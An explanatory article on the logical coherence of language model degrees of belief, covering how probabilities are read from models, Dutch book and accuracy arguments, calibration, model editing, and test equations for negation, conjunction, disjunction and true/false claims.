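# Logical coherence of language model beliefs under negation, conjunction, disjunction and true/false claims

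## What it means for a model's beliefs to be coherent

People increasingly ask language models for probabilities, such as how likely a share price is to fall. A model's degree of belief in a claim, meaning any statement that is true or false, is the probability the model gives it under some stated method of reading that probability off. A set of degrees of belief is coherent when all of them could come from one probability distribution.

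*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives a small example of incoherence. Asked about a single case, a system gives the statement "the claim is supported" a probability of 0.7. It gives the opposite statement, "the claim is not supported", a probability of 0.6. Exactly one of these statements is true, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.3. An automated pipeline that uses such probabilities can act differently on the same evidence depending on how the question is worded. Suppose it calls in a human reviewer whenever the probability that a claim is not supported is above 0.5. If the question is phrased negatively, the pipeline gets 0.6 and calls the reviewer. If it is phrased positively, the pipeline gets 0.7, computes 0.3 for the opposite, and lets the claim through.

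### Where a model's answers come from

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a sentence, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the sequence and on the model's weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside its network. Large models have many billions of weights.

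Developers set a model's weights in stages. Pretraining adjusts them gradually until the predicted probabilities come close to the way text actually continues in a very large collection. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) points out that this collection contradicts itself in many places, so there is no particular reason to expect a model that learned it faithfully to be consistent. Fine-tuning is further training with a more specific aim. Developers may train the model on questions and answers, or use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then shifts the weights towards outputs that would score well. The ratings can reward truthfulness, which pretraining on ordinary text does not target.

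Model editing aims to change one fact, along with whatever follows from it, and leave everything else the model has learned as it was. This purpose is much narrower than that of fine-tuning, and it is the main difference between the two, since an edit is often itself a short round of fine-tuning. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual set-up, in which a fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Beyoncé, latest album and *Cowboy Carter*. The editor takes a prompt such as "Beyoncé's latest album is" and changes the weights until the model continues with the new answer instead of the old one.

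Pretraining, fine-tuning and editing all change a model's weights, but prompting does not. If a user pastes a news article into the prompt, the model can use it to answer questions, but a new conversation without the article starts from the same weights as before. Information in the prompt can also contradict information in the weights. This distinction matters for coherence because drawing a conclusion from a sentence in the prompt is a different ability from recalling two facts, learned at different times, that agree with each other.

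These probabilities are not yet degrees of belief. After "The capital of France is", a model might give some probability to "Paris" and some to "a", since the sentence could continue "a popular destination". The probability of "a" reflects how people write, not doubt about which city is the capital. As Hofweber and colleagues point out, the model assigns probabilities to tokens, whereas degrees of belief apply to whole claims. Getting a degree of belief from the model therefore requires a readout, a procedure that turns its output into a probability for a claim, and different readouts can give different numbers.

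### "Not", "and", "or"

A compound claim is built from other claims using a connective: "not" (negation), "and" (conjunction) or "or" (disjunction). An atomic claim, such as "it will rain in London tomorrow", contains no connective. In logic, each connective is defined by a rule that determines whether the compound claim is true, given which of its parts are true. For two claims A and B, the rule must cover four cases: both are true, only A is true, only B is true, or neither is true.

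| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false | false |

The "or" of the last column is inclusive: it stays true when both parts are true.

The table can also represent a probability distribution. Each row is one possible combination of truth values for A and B, and gets a non-negative probability, with the four probabilities adding up to 1. The probability of any claim is the sum of the probabilities of the rows in which it is true. For example, if the rows have probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 from top to bottom, A has probability 0.4, B has 0.3, "A and B" has 0.1 and "A or B" has 0.6. Degrees of belief in these claims are coherent exactly when some assignment of probabilities to the rows produces all of them at once.

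Several rules follow from this picture. "A and B" can never be more probable than A, because every row that makes "A and B" true also makes A true. For the same reason, "A or B" can never be less probable than A. A claim and the statement that the claim is true hold in exactly the same rows, so a coherent model gives them the same probability. The probability of "A and B" equals the product of the two separate probabilities, which here would be 0.12, only if the two claims are independent, and coherence does not require that.

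### The axioms and the complement rule

The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov put the rules of probability into their standard form in 1933. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives a version for sentences, which in plain words runs as follows:

1. No claim has a probability below 0.
2. A logical truth, meaning a claim that is true in every possible case, has probability 1.
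3. If two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate probabilities.

The rule that the opening example broke follows in two steps. A and "not A" are never true together, so by the third axiom

p(A or not A) = p(A) + p(not A).

But "A or not A" is true in every row of the table, which makes it a logical truth, and by the second axiom its probability is 1. Hence p(A) + p(not A) = 1, or

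p(not A) = 1 − p(A).

To be coherent, a system that assigns probability 0.7 to "the claim is supported" must therefore assign 0.3 to "the claim is not supported". The axioms don't determine whether 0.7 was a reasonable probability in the first place. They constrain how probabilities relate to one another, but they fix specific values only for logical truths and falsehoods. For example, the probabilities for a die that lands on six half the time satisfy the axioms as well as those for a fair die.

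### Why incoherent prices lose money

The classic argument for obeying the axioms treats degrees of belief as prices. If a ticket pays $1 when a claim is true and nothing otherwise, someone whose degree of belief in the claim is 0.7 should regard 70 cents as a fair price to buy or sell it at. A "Dutch book" is a set of bets at such prices that guarantees one side a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti called degrees of belief "coherent" if no Dutch book can exploit them.

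In the simplest case, also from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has a degree of belief of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation. This person will pay $1.02 for the two tickets together. Only one of them will pay out $1, so the person loses 2 cents whether the claim is true or false. At the prices in the opening example, the loss is 30 cents. When the two degrees of belief add up to less than 1, the opponent buys the tickets instead. A person who sells them for 40 and 50 cents takes in 90 cents and must pay out $1.

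A bettor can exploit violations of the other axioms in the same way. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models about the next day's return on a stock, measured in standard deviations. In one especially incoherent set of answers, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The third range combines the first two, so its probability should have been their sum, 0.7833. A bettor could buy tickets on the two smaller ranges, sell a ticket on the combined range and keep about 3.3 cents whatever the return, because the payouts would cancel.

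Any set of prices that violates the axioms provably allows a Dutch book. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that prices that obey the axioms allow no Dutch book if the bets are restricted in certain ways.

Philosophers dispute how much the argument proves. An incoherent person can refuse to bet, may never meet a clever opponent, and could even gain if the opponent took the wrong side of the same bets. The axioms also demand probability 1 for every logical truth, including those nobody has yet recognised as such, where a degree of belief of one half may be more reasonable given the evidence. This last objection has little force against the failures discussed here, since it is easy to see that a claim and its negation exclude each other. A language model asked for a probability has usually staked no money, and Andrews and Sarkar treat the guaranteed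 profit purely as a measure of incoherence. On that reading, the argument still identifies a real fault, because a ticket on a claim and a ticket on its negation are together worth $1, but their prices in the opening example add up to $1.30.

### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

A model's beliefs can be coherent without being accurate. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent is perfectly coherent, whichever events one asks about. This absurd forecast is coherent because it puts all the probability on a single row of the truth table. Similarly, a model that was certain of one false but consistent story about the world would pass every coherence test. A model can also classify claims correctly and still be incoherent. If it gives a true claim a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.3, both are on the correct side of 0.5,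 but they add up to 1.2 instead of 1.

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, use the weather to distinguish inaccuracy from incoherence. Putting the chance of rain in London in December at 10 per cent is inaccurate, while putting the chance of rain and snow above the chance of rain is incoherent, whatever the weather is like. In practice, coherence and accuracy tend to go together. When Andrews and Sarkar ranked fifteen models by each, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. However, this result covers only those models on that task, and the definitions don't guarantee it.

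Developers report calibration more often than any other property. A model is calibrated when about 70 per cent of the claims to which it gives probability 0.7 are true, and likewise for every other value. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that calibration can be uninformative. A model that answers 60 per cent of questions correctly and reports a confidence of 0.6 every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers to trust.

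A model's probabilities can be perfectly calibrated on both claims and their negations and still be incoherent. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to each of 100 claims, half of which are true. It then gives 0.9 to 50 of the negations, 45 of which are true, and 0.1 to the other 50, 5 of which are true. Both sets of probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but every claim and its negation add up to 1.4 or 0.6 instead of 1. Calibration misses this because it averages over many claims, while coherence depends on the probabilities within each pair. Probabilities can also be coherent but uninformative. Li and colleagues describe a system that chooses among three labels, exactly one of which applies, and always gives each label one third and its negation two thirds. It satisfies every identity they test but gives no information about which label applies in a particular case.

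Matta and colleagues also found that a version of Llama-3.1-70B with additional reinforcement learning from human feedback had a lower calibration error than the original (0.325 against 0.365). However, its confidence in two-step questions was about 15 per cent less consistent with its confidence in the separate steps. Asking a smaller Llama model to think step by step improved both calibration and coherence. Because calibration can improve while coherence worsens, a better calibration score is weak evidence of better coherence.

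Coherence also differs from skill at logic puzzles. A puzzle states its premises in the prompt and asks for a conclusion, whereas coherence concerns the answers to questions that a user may ask separately, with no premises supplied. Matta and colleagues tested a Qwen model trained to reason at length before answering, using two-step questions such as "where was the director of this film born?". Anyone who can answer the whole question correctly can also answer the second step correctly once told who the director is, so the model's confidence on the whole question should never exceed its confidence on the second step. It did on 31 per cent of questions. Matta and colleagues measured confidence as the share of sixteen sampled answers that agreed, and some of the failure may come from that method.

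A model can satisfy one rule of coherence while breaking another. Imannezhad and colleagues had GPT-5, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025, judge how likely each candidate was to win various states in the 2020 US presidential election. The probabilities for the two candidates in a state added up to 1 almost exactly, with an average error of 0.00004. In the same sessions, the model rated the combination as more probable than one of its parts in 18.8 per cent of its judgments about two states together. The near-perfect sums call for some caution because the questions named the rival candidate instead of using the word "not", and the model could see its seven most recent answers, enough to cover all six single-state questions that opened each session.

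### Who needs coherent answers

If a model's probabilities are incoherent, people who rely on them cannot infer its answer to one question from its answers to related ones. Different users ask related questions in separate sessions, and software combines several probabilities about the same case into one decision. Andrews and Sarkar suggest that users may implicitly trust such forecasts to come from a single consistent picture of the world. A coherence check can show that this trust is misplaced even when nobody knows the right answers, so it can be used for events that have not happened yet.

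Others want to control what a model believes. Hase and colleagues list the usual reasons for editing: facts go out of date, training text contains sensitive information, and models make individual mistakes. Hofweber and colleagues add a concern from AI safety, which is that people would like to explain and predict AI systems' behaviour by their beliefs, as they commonly do with one another. Both aims presuppose that a belief is more than one sentence. Suppose an edit makes a model complete "The Space Needle is in" with "London". If the model still gives a high probability to "The Space Needle is not in London", the editor has changed a completion but cannot tell which of the two answers will guide the model's later behaviour.

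## How a degree of belief is read from a model, and whether it should be coherent

Researchers get degrees of belief from language models in five main ways. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) illustrates several of them with the claim that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*. The table extends this example to all five.

| Readout | What the model receives | What the researcher computes |
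|---|---|---|
| Sentence completion | "The director of *Fight Club* is" | the probability that "David Fincher" comes next |
| True/false | the quoted sentence "David Fincher directed *Fight Club*", followed by "is" | the probability that "True" comes next |
| Yes/no | "Did David Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" | the probability of "yes", divided by that of "yes" and "no" together |
| Written number | "How confident are you that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" | the number in the reply |
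| Repeated sampling | "Who directed *Fight Club*?", asked many times | the share of replies that name Fincher |

### Next-token probabilities

Sentence completion is the simplest way to read a degree of belief, because pretraining teaches a model to predict the next words. Hase and colleagues used it on a small model they had trained on an artificial language. Facts in this language have the form "subject relation object", as in "Arthur Green occupation architect", so the degree of belief is the probability of "architect" after "Arthur Green occupation". Only an object can follow those words, whereas an English prompt can have several correct completions. One prompt in a common editing dataset is about Tom Hanks's profession and has "actor" as its answer, but a Google search lists 13 professions for him. A model that knew them all would have to divide its probability among them, and the low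 probability of "actor" would look like doubt. Synonyms divide the probability in the same way. Longer phrases also tend to get lower probabilities, since the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Keeling and Street calculate that 50 words with a probability of 0.8 each have a combined probability of about 0.000014.

The true/false readout suits compound claims because "not A" or "A and B" fits inside the quotation marks as easily as A. Hase and colleagues could use the probability of "True" directly because their model had learned that only "True" or "False" follows a quoted sentence, and its probabilities for the two words added up to 1. An ordinary model might continue with "is a common belief", so a researcher has to divide the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". Sentence completion and the true/false readout can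 give different probabilities for the same fact, and the difference is the true/false gap.

Li and colleagues applied the yes/no readout to Qwen3.8-27B, a model with public weights. They took the 100 most likely first tokens of the reply, added up the probabilities of all spellings of "yes" and of "no" separately, and divided the "yes" total by the sum of the two totals. If "yes" has a total probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the degree of belief is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The sum of the two totals, here 0.8, is worth recording because a low value means the model was likely to write something other than "yes" or "no". Its median was 0.968, but it fell below 0.8 for about 30 per cent of the questions containing "or".

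Even when "yes" and "no" have nearly all the probability, the first token can mislead. For instance, the reply "No doubt he did" starts with "No" but means yes. Many current models also reason at length before they answer. Li and colleagues switched this off, so their yes/no readout measures the answer a model gives without that reasoning.

A model may also favour one answer whatever the question. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for the human tendency to agree with survey questions regardless of their content. The models answered 3,394 English questions about legal texts, once as a neutral choice between two labels and once as a yes/no question about the first label. The yes/no form raised the number of answers equivalent to the second label by between 31 and 203 per cent, the opposite of the human pattern. Braun concludes that models favour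 the word "no", even after "Do you disagree?", where "no" expresses agreement.

The figures for that last question don't clearly support this conclusion. GPT-4o chose the first label 2,129 times in the neutral version, so if its answers were consistent, it would have answered "no" to "Do you disagree?" 2,129 times. It did so only 1,476 times. All five models moved towards the second label, whichever word expressed it. The neutral prompt listed the first label before the second, and a preference for the first option could explain much of the pattern. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

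Any such lean affects coherence tests. Even when a model's judgement of the facts is sound, its probabilities for a claim and its negation will add up to less than 1 if it leans towards "no", and more than 1 if it leans towards "yes". Offering all the options in one multiple-choice question avoids this, because the probabilities of the tokens that can follow a single prompt always add up to 1. But the arithmetic guarantees that total, so it doesn't show how the model would answer separate questions.

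### Written numbers and repeated samples

Models round their probabilities when asked to write them as numbers. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B for 960 probabilities, it used only eight different values, and 70 per cent of its answers were either 0.05 or 0.95. If a model writes only those two values, its probabilities for a claim and its negation must add up to 1, 0.1 or 1.9, so they can't be slightly incoherent.

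*Rescaling confidence* (2026) finds the same habit in the token probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 100, multiples of five received over 92 per cent of the probability assigned to the five most likely tokens, in both Llama-4-Maverick and Qwen3-235B. On a scale from 0 to 20, they received less than 70 per cent, even though they make up a slightly larger share of that scale. This fits the explanation that models reproduce the round numbers people usually write. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes correcting this by taking the expected value over all the digits the model could have written at each position. If the first digit of a two-digit percentage is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, it contributes 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 87 instead of 90.

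Because each token is a random draw, a written number is only one of several the model could have produced. Repeated sampling deals with this by counting. If 95 of 100 replies name Fincher, the degree of belief is about 0.95. However, the count depends on settings that the user chooses, above all the temperature T. The model gives each token k a score x_k, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

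p_k = e^(x_k/T) / Σ_i e^(x_i/T)

Suppose two replies have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature T = 1. Their probabilities become 0.84 and 0.16 at T = 0.5, and 0.60 and 0.40 at T = 2. The model's weights are the same in all three cases, so its beliefs presumably are too. Keeling and Street suggest sampling at T = 1, the usual value in training, without filtering out unlikely tokens. Even then, they know of no mechanism that would tie the frequency of an answer to the strength of a belief. For one-word answers at these settings, the frequencies converge on the token probabilities as more samples are drawn, so sampling has the same faults as the yes/no readout.

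When a model reasons before it answers, its answer can vary with the reasoning. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. A single reply therefore reflects one piece of reasoning as well as the weights, and separating the two takes many replies. Small samples also add noise. If a coherent model says "yes" to a claim with probability 0.7 and to its negation with probability 0.3, the "yes" rates from sixteen samples of each will sum to 1 on average, but with a standard deviation of about 0.16.

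### Wording, and asking together or apart

All five readouts depend on wording. Keeling and Street point out that a model can give different probabilities for "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", even though the questions mean the same thing. Some of the apparent failure to understand "not" may therefore be ordinary sensitivity to phrasing. Li and colleagues cite an audit of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. In that audit, negating a question caused violations no larger than those from paraphrasing it. Li and colleagues' own study did not include paraphrases for comparison.

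Researchers must also choose whether to ask related questions in one conversation or in separate ones. In one conversation, a model that has given a claim 0.7 can answer the negation by subtracting that number from 1. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) notes that five estimates generated in one call are interdependent. With Jev, asking together or separately made no difference. When Li and colleagues sent it ten related questions in one request instead of separately, its answers shifted by 0.0116 on average, about as much as between two identical requests (0.0118). Jev's design isn't public, so this result may not apply to models that write their answers one after another.

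### Two channels for uncertainty

Hase and colleagues describe a deeper problem. A model can express uncertainty both through its token probabilities and through the meaning of what it writes. Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident that Beyoncé's last album is *Cowboy Carter*. It could give "Cowboy Carter" a probability of 0.8, or it could give a probability of 1 to the longer answer "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". In the second case the title also has a probability of 1, because the answer begins with it, and anyone who looked only at token probabilities would conclude that the model was certain.

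This matters when editing a belief. To raise the model's confidence to 95 per cent, an editor would normally train the title's token probability to 0.95, but the model might still write that it is 80 per cent sure. Always using the same channel doesn't solve this, because nobody knows which channel a given model uses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback encourages models to put uncertainty into words, or to leave it out, and on some benchmarks it makes token probabilities less well calibrated. Pretrained models might therefore express their confidence through token probabilities, and fine-tuned models through words. Testing that guess would require an independent record of what a model knows.

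Smolin and Wilder treated belief as a hidden quantity that a model's answers reflect imperfectly. They took 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of deception, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Nine language models answered 16 questions about each case. One question asked for a numerical probability, and most of the others asked for decisions, such as whether to accept a bet. A statistical model then estimated a single number for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. In the best language models, the written probability alone achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. In weak models, it predicted the other answers much less well. Weak models also often required a higher degree of belief before acting when the decision was a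 bet. The study supports using written numbers with strong models, but it didn't compare them with token probabilities.

### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence, the philosophers' term for degree of belief, from token probabilities alone. Their proposal, the Minimal Assent Connection, starts from the probability that the model answers "yes" to the question "Is it the case that A?" This understates the model's assent, because the model can also agree by writing "yeah", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". They add up the probabilities of all replies that affirm A and call the total as(A), for assent.

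The total is still too low, because some probability goes to replies that avoid the question, such as a statement that an AI can't address such matters. The remedy is to add up the denials as well, which gives ds(A), for dissent, and to ignore everything else:

cr(A) = as(A) / (as(A) + ds(A))

If affirmations have a total probability of 0.6 and denials 0.3, the credence is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. The yes/no readout approximates this using only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and the approximation error has to be measured for each model.

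Hofweber and colleagues leave out replies such as "I am quite sure" and "it is doubtful". A rational speaker should say "I am certain" only if the credence is high, but they want to measure a model's credence separately from whether its phrasing matches it. Keeling and Street reject the same formula because of this omission. In their view, "probably" and "unsure" express attitudes to the claim just as "yes" does, so they can't be ignored like irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.02, "no" 0.001 and "I'm not sure" nearly all the rest, the formula yields a credence of 0.95, even though the model will almost certainly say it doesn't know. Keeling and Street offer no better formula, since it is unclear how to combine a 70 per cent probability of "yes" with a 12 per cent probability of "probably". Researchers who use the formula should at least report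 how much of the probability it covers, as Li and colleagues did.

The definition applies only to what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, so it would give the wrong credences for a model that lies. It also allows a model to be incoherent, because the probability of assenting to "not A" need not equal the probability of dissenting from A. They treat that equality as a norm that a rational believer should meet. If they had defined the credence in "not A" as 1 − cr(A), no model could fail a negation test.

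### Which models ought to be coherent

Hofweber and colleagues argue that norms of rationality apply to some language models and not to others, depending on what their developers trained them to do. On their view, a model to which the norms apply is irrational if it has contradictory beliefs, just as a person would be. The other models are no more subject to these norms than a toaster is.

The argument is that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. Pretraining adjusts a model's internal states so that they help predict text. A false representation that improves the predictions isn't defective, so on this account it isn't a belief, and a purely pretrained model need not be coherent. Fine-tuning in which human raters reward truthful answers can make truth part of the purpose of those states. Connecting a model to a camera, or deliberately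 choosing true text for its training, could have the same effect.

If a model's degrees of belief are meant to be accurate, an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998 shows that they should also be coherent. Unlike the Dutch book argument, it doesn't involve bets. Suppose a model has degrees of belief of 0.7 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation, and inaccuracy is the sum of their squared distances from the facts, with a true claim counted as 1 and a false one as 0. The inaccuracy is 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 if the claim is true and 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 if it is false. The coherent pair 0.55 and 0.45 has a lower inaccuracy in both cases, 0.405 and 0.605. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of degrees of belief, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the facts are.

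The weakest step is the claim that fine-tuning makes a model aim at truth. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters can reward only what they believe to be true, and that raters also reward answers for being helpful, concise or elegant.

If the argument is right, a failed coherence test is hard to interpret. A purely pretrained model may fail only because it has faithfully learned contradictory text. A model fine-tuned for truthfulness ought to be coherent, but it was also pretrained, so we can't tell from the test whether it failed because it is irrational or because it reproduces contradictions in its pretraining text. Hofweber and colleagues propose training models from scratch on text whose consistency the researchers control, and they later did so with Hase.

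Contradictory training text may be a weaker excuse for incoherence than it seems. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran et al., 2025) tested pretrained models from five families that had no fine-tuning. When evidence appeared in the prompt, larger and more capable models changed their probabilities by amounts closer to those Bayes' theorem prescribes. This suggests that pretrained models can become more coherent without any training for truthfulness, though it doesn't show that they ought to be coherent.

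### Many speakers, a store of text, and the cost of coherence

Some researchers deny that a language model has a single set of beliefs. Its training text comes from many authors who disagree, and to predict that text well, the model has to infer who is writing and continue as that person would. The same model can continue a doctor's letter and a flat-earther's blog, and neither continuation reveals what the model itself believes. Hase and colleagues quote Jacob Andreas, who holds that beliefs exist only for the individual speakers a model is simulating. On this view, if the model simulates different speakers when asked about a claim and about its negation, assigning them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 is no more irrational than a disagreement between two people. The failed coherence test would show that the prompts had not determined which speaker the model should simulate.

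Smolin and Wilder's results count against this view, at least for strong models answering ordinary questions. Their single number per case predicted the other answers well, scoring 0.8 to 0.95 for the most capable models on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Allowing two hidden numbers per case did not detectably improve the predictions. But the questions did not ask the models to take on different personas, which is where simulated speakers should differ most. A single belief can also be incoherent. If a model's probabilities for a claim and its negation always added up to 1.3, one hidden number could still predict both perfectly.

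On another view, a model is a store of text. A library with books by rival scholars isn't irrational, and it would be less useful if the librarians removed every contradiction. If a model is like a library, a failed test reflects the text its developers chose and how they stored it, and they are responsible for making the contents consistent. Hase and colleagues point to evidence that people use chatbots in place of search engines. The main difficulty with the comparison, which they also note, is that developers train chatbots to some extent to be truthful and consistent. Nobody knows how far the effects of that training extend. The distinction matters little for software that acts on a model's probabilities, because contradictory answers do the same damage whoever is responsible.

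Even an agent with beliefs of its own might be right to tolerate some incoherence. Checking whether a set of compound claims can all be true is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast in every case. A truth table for 30 atomic claims has more than a billion rows. Hase and colleagues appeal to what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, or settling for a result that is good enough. An AI agent that traced every consequence of each new fact would have no computing time left for its task. This is a good reason to excuse incoherence across large sets of linked claims, but not between a single claim and its negation, since the agent only has to subtract the claim's probability from 1 to get the negation's.

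### Coherence as a matter of degree

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, use exact coherence as a reference point and measure how far models are from it. Their main interest is a related property, the stability of a belief. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile, although the two probabilities are the same. To measure this, they take all the other claims that the model does not reject and ask how many of them leave the belief standing:

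stability of P = share of non-rejected claims x for which p(P given x) > t

Here t is the threshold above which the model counts as believing something. A stability of 0.88 means the belief survives 88 per cent of the other claims.

The probabilities come from a probe, a small classifier that sorts statements into true, false and neither. Researchers train it on a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a sentence. For the conditional probability, Dies and colleagues gave the model the sentence "Given x, P" and applied a second probe to the resulting activations. They tested 12 models with between 3 and 72 billion weights, using statements about the locations of cities, the medical uses of drugs and the definitions of words.

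At most 0.21 per cent of the pairs of statements had exactly coherent probabilities, so the models almost always failed an all-or-nothing standard. But they were usually close to coherent, with a median distance from the nearest coherent probabilities of 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for drugs and 0.062 for definitions. This distance is the root-mean-square difference across the nine probabilities for each pair, so a distance of 0.05 can still mean that two of the nine are off by about 0.11. The coherence conditions also concern two statements and the conditional that links them, so a small distance doesn't guarantee a small negation gap. On this approach, the size of a failure matters as much as whether there is one. The probabilities of a claim and its negation break the axioms whether they add up to 1.01 or 1.6, but only the larger error is likely to change a decision.

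Typical stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for drugs and 0.74 for definitions, and a belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation. To see whether stability matters for behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, then challenged the model's answer to each three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence in the less stable belief moved more on average. The evidence for any one combination is weaker, since the 95 per cent confidence interval was entirely on the expected side of zero in only 11, and entirely on the other side in one. Stability scores also change with the type of probe and the way conditional probabilities are estimated, so they are better for ranking beliefs than as absolute values. High stability isn't always desirable, because a false belief that no evidence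 can shift is also very stable.

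## The tests for true/false claims, negation, conjunction and disjunction

Hase and colleagues test coherence with four equations, each relating probabilities that they read separately from the model. A model's score is the average absolute difference between an equation's two sides, so 0 is best. They call all four equations "basic logical axioms of probability". That description fits the equation for "not", but the true/false equation also depends on how the probabilities are read from the model, and the equations for "and" and "or" hold only when the two claims are independent.

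### The four equations

In the table, A and B are sentences in the artificial language the model learned, each made up of a subject s, a relation r and an object o. p(A) is the probability the model assigns to "True" after the quoted sentence A and the word "is".

| Check | Equation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| True/false | p(o after "s r") = p(A) | The model is as confident when it completes the sentence as when it calls the sentence true. |
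| Not | p(A) = 1 − p(not A) | The probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. |
| And | p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B) | The probability that both are true is the product of the separate probabilities. |
| Or | p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) − p(A) × p(B) | The probability that at least one is true is the sum of the separate probabilities minus their product. |

Suppose the model gives "architect" a probability of 0.7 as the completion of "Arthur Green occupation". It gives "True" a probability of 0.6 after the full sentence and 0.5 after the negated sentence. The true/false gap is 0.1. The negation gap, which is the distance between p(A) + p(not A) and 1, is also 0.1.

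The true/false equation assumes that only one object can correctly complete the sentence. This was true of the facts in the experiment, which came from the online database Wikidata, because Hase and colleagues kept only one object where Wikidata listed several for a subject and relation. But an English prompt can have several correct completions. A model might complete a sentence about Tom Hanks's profession with "actor" only 30 per cent of the time and still give "True" a probability of 0.99 after "Tom Hanks is an actor". The true/false gap would be 0.69 even though the two answers agree. For ordinary models, the check is sound only when a question has one answer with one usual wording, such as a person's year of birth.

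### Why the "and" and "or" equations are not axioms

Two neighbouring towns usually have the same weather. The probability of rain tomorrow is 0.5 in each town, 0.45 in both, and 0.55 in at least one. These numbers are coherent because they all follow from one assignment of probabilities to the rows of the truth table: 0.45 for rain in both towns, 0.05 each for rain in only the first and only the second, and 0.45 for rain in neither.

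For "and", the equation gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is 0.20 below the stated 0.45. For "or", it gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, which is 0.20 above the stated 0.55. A sensible forecaster would get an error of 0.20 on both checks, and could remove it only by ignoring that the towns share their weather.

A model that satisfies both equations exactly is coherent about A, B, "A and B" and "A or B". A coherent model can still fail them if it treats the claims as related, so a poor score doesn't always mean that the model is incoherent. The error that such a relation can explain depends on how uncertain the claims are. If both claims have probability 0.5, a coherent model's error can reach 0.25, the maximum for any pair of claims. If both have probability 0.9, it can reach only 0.09.

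Hase and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing the second sentence at random, so the two facts were usually unrelated. Someone who knew this would treat most pairs as nearly independent. A large error therefore indicates a fault in the model, but the fault could be a mistaken idea of how the facts are related rather than incoherence. Before any editing, the model's average error on "and" was 0.34, which is above the limit of 0.25 for coherent answers, so at least some of its answers must have been incoherent.

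### Checks that need no extra assumption

The truth table gives a rule for "or" that always holds. Adding p(A) to p(B) counts the row where both claims are true twice, and the rows where only one is true once. Adding p(A or B) to p(A and B) counts the same rows the same number of times. Hence

p(A or B) + p(A and B) = p(A) + p(B).

This is known as inclusion–exclusion. In the example of the two towns, both sides equal 1.

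For "and", the axioms give a range instead of a single value:

max(0, p(A) + p(B) − 1) ≤ p(A and B) ≤ min(p(A), p(B)).

The upper limit holds because "A and B" can't be more probable than either of its parts. The lower limit follows from inclusion–exclusion, because p(A or B) can't exceed 1. If A has probability 0.7 and B has 0.6, "A and B" must be between 0.3 and 0.6. These limits are called Fréchet bounds.

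If p(A and B) is within its range and inclusion–exclusion holds, these four claims need no further check, because subtraction then gives a non-negative probability for each row of the truth table, and the four probabilities add up to 1. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) is a set of 50 coherence rules for models that, like Jev, return probabilities instead of text. It includes inclusion–exclusion and the upper limit on "and", but leaves out the lower limit on "and" and both limits on "or" because they follow from the rules it includes.

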